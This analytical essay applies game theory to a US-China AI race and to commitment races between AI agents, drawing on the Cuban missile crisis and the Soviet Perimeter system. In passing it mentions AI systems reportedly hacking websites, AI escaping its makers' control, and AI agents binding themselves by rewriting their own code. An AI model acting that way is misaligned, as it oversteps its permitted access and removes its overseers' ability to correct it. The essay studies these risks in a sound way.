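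Suppose yielding is worth −3 to the United States and −1 to China, and each step in a crisis is riskier than the last. The United States takes a step with a 5% chance of collision, China responds with a 10% step, and the United States responds with a 15% step. Each hopes the other will then yield. China's next step would carry a 20% risk, which is more than it would accept even if the United States were certain to yield immediately afterwards, so China yields. By then the two have run a combined risk of about 27% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85). China would never have accepted that much risk in one step, but when it decides on its next step, it no longer counts the risks it has already survived.

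### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union withdraw the missiles. The blockade did not force Khrushchev to remove the missiles already there, but it brought American and Soviet forces close together at sea, where an incident might start a war that neither leader had ordered.

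On 27 October alone, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. Accepting a one-in-three chance of nuclear war to win would make sense only if yielding was about a third as bad as the war. It is hard to believe that Kennedy thought so. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have reached that level of risk in stages, as in the example above.

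Nerve alone doesn't explain the outcome of the crisis either. The United States had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and in return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders seem to have concluded that events were slipping out of their control, and both made concessions.

### Which game is the AI race?

The games that writers on AI use differ in whether a player does better to hold back or to press when its rival presses, and in whether it does better to hold back too or to press and win when its rival holds back.

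| | If the rival holds back, press | If the rival holds back, hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **If the rival presses, hold back** | Chicken | Both hold back whatever the other does |
| **If the rival presses, press** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |

The distinction between Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma matters much less for brinkmanship than for irreversible commitments, which work only against a rival that would rather yield than collide. If China values yielding at −9, it is playing Chicken, but it will accept a 91% risk of disaster before it yields. An American government that raised the risk by 10% or 20% would therefore add danger without making China yield. People who disagree about which game the two countries are playing often disagree about how bad it would be to come second.

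Reassurance can work in a Stag Hunt but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a side has reason to cheat even if it trusts its rival to cooperate.

### If the rival races anyway

In a RAND study with the Prisoner's Dilemma in its title, Abraham and colleagues derive the game's payoffs from four quantities. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. Countries that choose the same speed are equally likely to be first, while a cautious country facing an accelerating rival has a probability *x*, less than one half, of being first.

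Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but adds a loss of *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. With these values, if *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *c* is 25, neither wants to accelerate alone, and the game is a Stag Hunt, which the study calls a coordination game.

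If one country is already accelerating, both will incur *c* whether or not the other joins in. Joining in then brings the same gain of 16 without any further loss. A country in this model always matches an accelerating rival, so the race can never be a game of Chicken.

The result depends on the assumption that a second reckless country adds no danger. Suppose instead that *c* is 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do. Matching the rival then gains a country 16 but raises *c* by 20, so it is better to hold back, and the game becomes Chicken. Abraham and colleagues list added danger from a second country among the changes that could alter their conclusions. If both countries finish their systems, this seems at least as plausible as their own assumption, because two projects that each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe have a 19% chance together. In the model,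 however, only one country ever builds AGI.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Until it does, caution may earn more than haste, for example because safer products sell better. In the example with *c* at 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives. If each country sticks to one speed until then, and the chance that AGI arrives is 10% per round, mutual caution is stable as long as it earns at least 0.67 points more per round than accelerating alone. At 50% per round, it would have to earn at least 6 points more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer.

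A more pessimistic model starts with the race already under way. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when a country would deploy an AGI that might be unsafe. The country pays *I* to deploy it. With probability π the system is safe and brings a prize *V*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs both countries *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

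- for the country that deploys: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the country that waits while its rival deploys: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. The country therefore deploys whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost 500. A country will race for any prize above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values, where countries race at an expected loss, the "suicide region". With a prize of 100, deploying brings an expected loss of 30, while waiting for the rival to deploy brings an expected loss of 100. A worse disaster widens the region. If it would cost 5,000, the upper limit rises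 to 1,262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system when the country waits. The rival's project might fail, run short of chips or be sabotaged, or the rival might prefer to wait too. If the chance that it deploys is *k*, waiting brings an expected loss of only *k*(1 − π)*D*, and the size of the disaster matters again. With a prize of 100 and a disaster of 500, a country should deploy only if *k* is above 30%. With a disaster of 5,000, *k* would have to be above 93%. A larger disaster therefore discourages deployment unless the country is certain that its rival will deploy anyway.

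The two systems may also differ in safety. If a country thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, a possible disaster with a loss of 500 points adds 50 points to the value of going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. A country that thought its rival was more careful would instead have more reason to let the rival go first as the possible disaster got worse. But each side is more likely to think it is the more careful one, and if both do, at least one must be wrong.

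Tan proposes remedies that change the payoffs. If a country forfeits a deposit when it deploys an uncertified system, the risk no longer cancels out, although Tan concedes that nobody could deposit enough to match a global catastrophe. If the winner shares the prize, countries have less reason to fear coming second. In the example with a disaster of 500, the loser would need to receive about 48% of the prize for both countries to wait as long as their joint interest requires.

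### If the rival would hold back too

Katzke and Futerman think racing states misjudge the value of winning. They argue that, besides the danger of a Chinese attack, an AI powerful enough to defeat any army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever commanded it could use it to overthrow the government at home. A state that expects these dangers would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it first.

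They call the resulting game a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. Inspections could provide that much confidence even if they were far from perfect.

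The low figure comes from assuming that winning the race is worth much less than mutual restraint, and that governments know this. Elsewhere in the paper, Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that cared only about avoiding these two outcomes would go ahead. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, so it would have to be more than 90% confident of Chinese restraint. The trust needed can therefore range from 11% to 90%, depending on how dangerous a government thinks its own project is.

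Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh an interest in survival. Breaking a promise might damage a government's reputation, but that is a small penalty if the government could lose its independence by keeping the promise.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a self-interested state to pause. In the calculation, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. The harm from a catastrophe is measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. If the loser gets nothing, the paper's formulas give these thresholds.

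| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Two equal rivals, twice the uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning | At any cost | 1.4 |
| A laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the model, two equal rivals both race if a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. If it is three times as bad, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. If it is ten times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Changing only this ratio can therefore produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a safe outcome.

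When one side is clearly ahead and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good, the leader will pause but the laggard won't. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard's best hope is to overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

These results depend on a state being able to pause and still win. In the model, a pause is a slower but perfectly safe way of developing superintelligence, and two equal rivals that both pause each still have a 50% chance of developing it first. A true moratorium would instead preserve the status quo, which a confident leader might value less than its chance of winning. A state that pauses alone against an equal rival still wins 18% of the time, which prevents some of the catastrophes the rival would have caused. If that chance were zero, as Tan assumes, pausing alone would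 prevent nothing, and no catastrophe would be bad enough to justify it.

The 15% figure is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one of these surveys, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Of the four models, Tan's and Katzke and Futerman's make the strongest assumptions, in opposite directions. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy, while Katzke and Futerman assume that winning is nearly worthless. The other two models are more useful because they show how a government's choice changes with its estimates, though both assume that the two governments agree about the danger.

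### How AI risk differs from nuclear risk

In a nuclear crisis, a state that backs down greatly reduces the danger to itself, whereas a country that stops building AI may still suffer from a catastrophe that its rival causes. Tan uses this contrast to explain why deterrence worked in the Cold War. A state that did not strike first could expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it had to wait.

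A country's own AI system can also be dangerous, even when no rival is racing. In the running example, a collision happens only if both sides press. Suppose instead that a country racing alone has a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe, which would give it a payoff of −10 instead of 1. Its expected payoff from racing is then 1 − 11*r*, which is negative when *r* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A government that believed the risk was higher would not race even if its rival had stopped. Nuclear weapons had no close equivalent, because governments did not expect that building more of them would cause an accidental launch.

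Brinkmanship also requires both sides to see the danger growing. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev could count the incidents and decide that they had gone far enough. An AI developer might train a more capable system without any visible sign that it was close to losing control. Smaller accidents may provide some warning. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* mentions that in 2026 OpenAI's systems hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. But people can interpret such an incident as a sign of worse to come or as a fault that engineers will fix. Tan expects limited disasters to change little, because the winner would still take everything.

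A military accident may be easier to imagine, but its consequences are also uncertain. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. He expects deadly mistakes to recur until one is bad enough to make everyone reconsider.

The most important difference for bargaining is that one side may not believe in the danger at all. Suppose each further step in the race really has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and both sides have a critical risk of 18%. If China estimates the chance correctly and the United States thinks it is 2%, China yields and the United States wins because it underestimates the risk. If both think the chance is 2%, they might take ten such steps believing the total risk is about 18%, when it is really about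 89%.

Brinkmanship gives a government a reason to appear unworried. If it admits that it fears a catastrophe, its rival learns that it may be willing to give way, while dismissing the danger makes it look prepared to continue. But dismissing the danger may also persuade the rival that an offer of mutual restraint would be pointless.

### What leaders say about losing control

A short article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the suicide-region argument to policy. It assumes both Washington and Beijing know the technology is unsafe but race because they fear losing more than they fear the technology. In 2026, the two presidents described the danger differently, at least in public.

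According to CBS News, Xi Jinping warned in June of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he called on countries to keep it under human control. He also wanted early warning and emergency response systems, Daily Sabah reports. When he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that China and the US should coordinate to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

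These statements do not show that Xi would accept a slower pace. His government rejected the calls for a slowdown in September, when its foreign ministry said that "narratives of threat" disrupted global AI governance, according to CBS News. "Human control" could mean preventing a superintelligent system from escaping its makers, or it could mean keeping soldiers in charge of weapons or officials in charge of chatbots. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Chinese account of the talks referred to jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Governments can agree to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI without believing that AI itself might escape control.

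Trump was more dismissive. In September he called warnings of an AI threat a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the models' terms, he was describing a winner-take-all race with almost no shared danger. Abraham and colleagues expect both countries to accelerate under those conditions.

By November Trump's language was milder. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that called for care, according to Daily Sabah. He also said there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He later told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal guardrails would be a good thing, HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

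The presidents' understanding on military decisions is clearer, but VOA notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It also covers a different danger, because a country could keep humans involved in every military decision and still lose control of a system it had built for research or business.

These statements required little sacrifice, and both presidents had tactical reasons for what they said. China trails the United States and might catch up if safeguards slowed the leader. Admitting the danger would strengthen the case for slowing down, which gave the American president a reason not to admit it. CBS News quotes Leia Wang as saying that the American government thinks AI is risky but worries more about technological competition with China.

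The pattern is still surprising given the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader should find it easier to pause than the laggard. They argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. In 2026, however, the president of the leading country publicly mocked the warnings, and the president of the trailing country repeated them while his government refused to slow down. The model depends on how much of a chance of winning each side would give up to avoid a catastrophe, and neither president said how much he would.

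## Commitments made by both sides

A government that raises a shared risk step by step can stop if its rival refuses to yield, but one that has made itself unable to yield has given up that option. Such a commitment wins if only one side makes it. Both sides have the same reason to make it, however, and if both do, neither can back down and the result is the worst outcome.

### When attempts to commit can fail

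Attempts to commit sometimes fail. A legislature may leave a loophole in a law, or voters may not care that their leader broke a pledge. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to try to bind themselves to press, without seeing the other's decision. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. An unbound side yields to a bound one, and two unbound sides both yield and each get a payoff of 0.

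If China tries, the United States can expect:

- from trying: −10*q*² + *q*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)*q* = −10*q*²
- from not trying: −*q*

If China tries, the United States does better by trying too when *q* is below 0.1. If China doesn't try, the United States gets *q* by trying and 0 by not trying, so it tries. Each side therefore tries when *q* is below 0.1, whatever it expects the other to do. When *q* is above 0.1, each side wants to try only if the other is unlikely to, so both trying is no longer an equilibrium.

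| Chance that an attempt works | Chance of collision if both try | Payoff to each if both try | Payoffs if only one tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | −0.025 | 0.05 and −0.05 |
| 10% | 1% | −0.1 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| 50% | 25% | −2.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 100% | 100% | −10 | 1 and −1 |

With reliable devices, the two sides are back in a game of Chicken, this time over who gets to commit.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled attempts at commitment whose strength is uncertain. Two bargainers each demand a share of something valuable. After making its demand, each learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would. If the demands are incompatible, each decides whether to stick to its own or accept what the other has offered. If both stick, they fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both.

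Even weak commitments can prevent agreement. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that when high costs of backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. The example with *q* below 10% suggests why. A rival is so unlikely to be stuck with its demand that asking for too much is nearly safe, so both sides do it.

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises a gloomier result, which the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached in 2008. They found that clashing commitments may be unavoidable if the parties can attempt them only before negotiating and the attempts may fail. In a simple version, two sides divide a prize worth 1. A side that alone succeeds in committing takes everything, two uncommitted sides split the prize equally, and two committed sides get nothing. If each attempt works 90%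 of the time and the rival tries, a side can expect 0.095 on average from trying and 0.05 from not trying. Both therefore try, and they fail to agree 81% of the time.

The small chance that a commitment will fail encourages both sides to commit, which can leave them without a deal. If the rival's attempt were certain to succeed, a side would gain nothing by committing too, and even a slight drawback would deter it. Because the rival might fail, committing offers a chance of the whole prize at no added risk, since getting no deal is no worse than conceding everything.

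In the game of Chicken, a collision is far worse than conceding, which discourages both sides from trying to commit. If a collision meant losing 2 points instead of 10, both would try whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Clashing commitments, like fights over reputation, are therefore more likely in a dispute over chip licences than in one that both sides think could end in catastrophe.

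### Time, numbers and fairness

A clash between commitments need not be permanent. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, modelled commitments that lapse at random. The two sides begin with incompatible demands, wait until one commitment lapses, and then agree. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. An export ban that expires unless a government renews it could work this way. But waiting helps only if the clash merely delays a deal. Two countries whose rushed AI has already caused a disaster cannot wait for a better one.

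Adding parties can make agreement harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines negotiators who declare in advance that they will reject any proposal giving them less than a chosen amount. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful conflict, and there are efficient equilibria only when declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A worldwide pause in AI development would be closer to the unanimous case, because an outvoted country could keep developing AI.

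Laboratory subjects have done better than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other could reject it, leaving the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, both could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share. Theory suggested that the proposer would gain nothing by committing, and that the responder would demand 10 euros. Instead, both tended to commit to an even split, and in late rounds almost every pair reached a deal. In pairs who could not commit, responders still often rejected the proposal.

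The players had an obvious fair division, small stakes and several rounds of practice. Rivals in an AI race have no equally obvious way to split a lead or a military advantage, and they may get no practice.

### The race to commit first

In the example with probability *q*, each side knows that the other may be trying to commit. The situation is worse when each is confident that it is first. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 5% chance that China has already bound itself to press. Binding itself without checking is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, while remaining unbound is worth −0.05. If China reasons the same way, both bind themselves, and each loses 10 instead of gaining the 0.45 it expected.

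The United States would benefit from being able to check instantly whether China had already bound itself. It would then bind itself only if China had not, for an expected payoff of 0.90. But checking takes time, and China might bind itself in the meantime. If the delay raises the chance that China binds itself first by more than 22.5 percentage points, the United States does better to commit without checking.

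Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap. He is concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents make threats whenever they expect to gain from them, and give in whenever resisting would leave them worse off. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns about the other's commitments, since learning of one would make it give in. An agent that commits without studying its rival is in the stronger position if the rival studies it before deciding, even if the agent does not commit earlier in time.

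Early commitments are also likely to be poor, because the agents make them while they know little about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define a fair demand differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

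The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions both sound reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose systems A and B must divide 100 computers and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100, and B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of what it could use, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed itself to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to about 117 computers, and each thinks the other is bullying it out of a fair share.

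Kokotajlo argues that intelligent systems would not necessarily see the danger and wait, because the incentive to commit early affects them before they have had time to become wise about it. He also thinks AI systems could bind themselves more firmly than people can, by changing their own code, and might care less about their reputations. He is not certain the problem is serious, and his argument is about possible agents, with no evidence from existing ones.

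Governments are less exposed to this danger because they seldom make major commitments instantly, and their officials can usually learn of a rival's public laws and deployments before acting. The danger is greater when orders are secret or when governments hand decisions to fast automated systems.

### Refusing to reward a commitment

Committing first helps a side only if the other side gives in. The other side can therefore adopt a policy of refusing just often enough to remove the gain. Suppose two people must divide $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, she can accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so asking for $5 would have earned more.

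In the running example, the United States could announce that it will press with a probability of 10% if China has bound itself. China's expected payoff from binding itself is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is lower than its payoff if neither side commits. If China binds itself anyway, the United States gets 0.9 points less on average under this policy than it would by yielding.

This approach limits the damage when the sides disagree about fairness. If A demands 67 computers and B thinks 50 is fair, B would reject the demand about a quarter of the time instead of always. But the policy is itself a commitment, and it deters only a rival that learns of it in time. A rival that expects such resistance may also commit early to ignoring it, for the same reason it wanted to commit first.

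*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligent system should not simulate its rival until after making its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim, saying only that the proposal could stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Programs that read each other

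A commitment can avoid some collisions if it is conditional on what the other side has committed to do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this idea in games where each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium among such programs.

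In the classic example, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at best the payoff for mutual defection. Neither player therefore has a reason to change.

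In Chicken, both sides could submit a program that checks whether the two programs match. If they match, a shared coin toss decides who yields, and if they don't, the program presses. When both sides submit this program, each gets 0 on average. A player that switched to another program would face a rival that presses, and could get at most −1, by yielding.

Checking whether two programs match is fragile, because one extra space or a different variable name makes programs that do the same thing count as different. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs tried to analyse each other's code. This worked so badly that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*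 (2025) cites research showing that simulation can help when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation but can also make new threats possible.

Modern AI systems are much harder to read than tournament programs. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that rival systems could jointly build a more capable one to verify their intentions. The verifier might be very expensive, and it would have to detect anything a system had secretly arranged in the outside world before the inspection. Governments are even harder to verify, because they can publish a conditional law and issue a secret order that contradicts it.

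Even perfectly readable programs do not determine who gets what. In Chicken, the matching programs could use a coin that favours the United States nine times in ten. China's expected payoff would be −0.8, still better than the −1 it could get by refusing and yielding. This is therefore also an equilibrium, as is using a coin that favours China. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that such results show which agreements are possible but do not help the players choose one.

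The race to commit can then reappear in the choice of programs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two AI assistants that need to agree on a meeting time. In Chicken, suppose China expects the American program to yield to any program that always presses, and to press against all others. China's best choice is then a program that always presses. If the United States expects the same of China's program, it also submits one that always presses, and the two collide. The programs could read each other's code, but each country had already chosen its program based on a mistaken guess about the other's.

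### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Rivals may fail to agree on one because they disagree about what would happen without a deal. In Chicken, a government that is sure its rival will yield sees no benefit in tossing a coin to decide who yields. It may also claim to be sure when it isn't, since admitting doubt would weaken its position.

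In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this disagreement, called a safe Pareto improvement. It changes the game so that everyone does at least as well as they would have done in the original, however they would have played it. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over territory. The parties could instead instruct their representatives to hold a lottery for the territory, in which each side's chance equals its chance of winning the war. Both would avoid the losses of war without reducing their chances of getting the territory.

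Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra move, "concede", that gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this move, because it always gets more by yielding. But the extra move creates a larger total to share. With the United States as the first player, the payoffs change as follows.

| | Original game | New game |
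|---|---|---|
| **Both press** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **United States presses, China yields** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **United States yields, China presses** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both yield** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players first agree what each combination of moves will mean. Each then writes "press" or "yield" on paper, and they reveal their choices together. If the United States writes "press" and China writes "yield", China actually concedes and the United States pays it 3. The payoffs are then 5 and 3. If both write "press", they hold a lottery with about a 42% chance of a real collision, and if there is no collision, both yield.

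Each new payoff lies halfway between the old one and 5. Every gain or loss from changing moves is therefore half as large as before, and the players have the same reasons to press or yield. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither can end up worse off.

The method can improve the outcome only if there is something extra to share. In the running example, the payoffs in every outcome without a collision add up to 0, the highest possible total. No agreement can raise one side's payoff in those outcomes without lowering the other's, so they must stay as they are. Keeping the same incentives then means keeping the collision at −10 too. The method therefore can't improve the outcome in this example, even with payments between the two sides.

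Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party could help in such cases. Suppose both sides agree that whenever both write "press", they will actually yield and each owe an outsider 10 points. An outsider who expects this to happen 1% of the time would pay each side up to 0.1 in advance. That payment raises every payoff by 0.1 without changing the incentives, so each side's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium rises from −0.1 to 0. But, like the deposit Tan proposes, the debt would have to be as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and nobody could make the United States or China pay it.

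Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common in randomly generated games. Random games are a useful test of the mathematics, but they don't show how often real disputes have a structure that allows such improvements. The players must also be able to make binding joint agreements, which hostile governments generally can't do.

### Renegotiation clauses

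The programs proposed by DiGiovanni and colleagues need no prior joint agreement. Each side writes an ordinary program for the dispute and adds a clause for renegotiation, which works in steps:

1. It calculates what the two ordinary programs would do to each other.
2. If both sides could do better, it checks whether the rival's program has a similar clause that accepts the same alternative.
3. If so, it carries out the alternative. Otherwise it follows the ordinary program.

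The sides could still name different alternatives, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, depending on what the rival's program accepts. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each side loses nothing by accepting enough alternatives to guarantee both sides a minimum. That minimum is a side's lowest payoff among the outcomes that leave no room for mutual improvement. In the running example it is −1, so two sides that would have collided each do no worse than if they had yielded.

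The proof assumes, among other things, that rivals will not punish a side for including such a clause. It also takes each side's beliefs about its rival as given, so governments might still press more often if they expected a clause to rescue them. Suppose renegotiation averts a collision nine times in ten, in which case each side loses 1 point instead of 10. When both sides press, each then loses 1.9 points on average. In the new mixed equilibrium, each side presses about 53% of the time, up from 10%. The chance of a collision rises from 1% to about 2.8%, and each side's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.53.

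A clause that usually works can make collisions more common among rivals who would otherwise have been careful. It helps most when each side has committed itself because it expected the other to yield. In that case, the clause reduces the probability of a collision from 100% to 10%.

Governments could add a clause to laws that require retaliation, suspending them for 90 days if the other country passes an incompatible law. This would give negotiators time to look for an alternative. The clause would have to be public before the dispute began, and each side would have to believe that the other's courts or officials would honour it.

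### Opening and closing information channels

All these remedies work better if each side learns what the other has committed to before making an irreversible choice. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a sketch published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in June 2026, includes this timing in its model. Two AI agents first decide how they will bargain and then bargain over a resource. Before bargaining starts, each can commit to some rules, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing.

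An agent can commit in stages. It might first promise to include a renegotiation clause, and choose its demands only once it knows more about its rival. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice demands everything if she can prove that her rival, Bob, would eventually accept. Otherwise she insists on at least half, and fights if they disagree. Alice can take advantage of Bob if he always gives in and still reach a deal if he insists on half, but they fight if he has committed to demanding 70%.

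Open communication channels reduce the risk that both sides commit without knowing what the other has done. They also expose an agent to pressure, because a rival gains from a commitment only if the agent will learn of it. Alice might therefore close her channel until she is ready to make a better commitment. If Bob expects this, he has less reason to make an extreme demand in the meantime. But he may close his channel too, and then neither will learn of the other's commitments.

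DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. The model also leaves out reputations, third parties and the choices of the people who build the agents. Unlike most earlier work, it doesn't assume that the agents judge each other correctly or reach an equilibrium. This makes it a better description of a race to commit, but it also means the model alone doesn't predict how often the agents would fight.

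For governments, a channel could be a hotline or a requirement to give notice before a commitment takes effect. A 30-day notice period would give the other side time to respond and the side giving notice time to withdraw. It would also postpone the standoff to the end of the 30 days, when each side would want the other to withdraw first. Notice helps only if both governments can still change course during that period, which means neither can have already started a system that acts without further orders.

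## Automated retaliation and AI decision-makers

A machine that retaliates without human approval would make a threat credible even if nobody would want to carry it out when the time came. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War*, published in 1960. He imagined a "doomsday machine", a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. Sensors across the United States would report to a computer, which would set the device off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

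A doomsday machine has the same effect as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken. If the other side presses ahead, a collision follows automatically, even if the machine's owner would by then much rather yield. Kahn thought such a machine might deter an attack better than an ordinary arsenal, but he did not want anyone to build one because a single failure would kill everybody.

### Perimeter

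The Soviet Union built a more limited system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

1. Once officials had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked.
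3. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

On this account, Perimeter was only partly automatic, because people had to switch it on and the official in the bunker could still refuse to launch. Some descriptions suggest it could send the launch orders itself.

Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, and the public learned of it only after the Cold War. It could not have deterred an American government that did not know about it. In the 1964 satire *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union makes the same mistake. It builds a doomsday machine but delays announcing it, and an American bomber sets it off.

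Although a secret system like Perimeter deters nobody, it can reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a warning that might be false. One such false warning came in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites detected sunlight on high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm and waited.

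### Do people believe an automated threat?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable if a machine would carry it out. British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the basic version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the other versions, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Depending on the version, either Putin would make the final decision himself or an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft.

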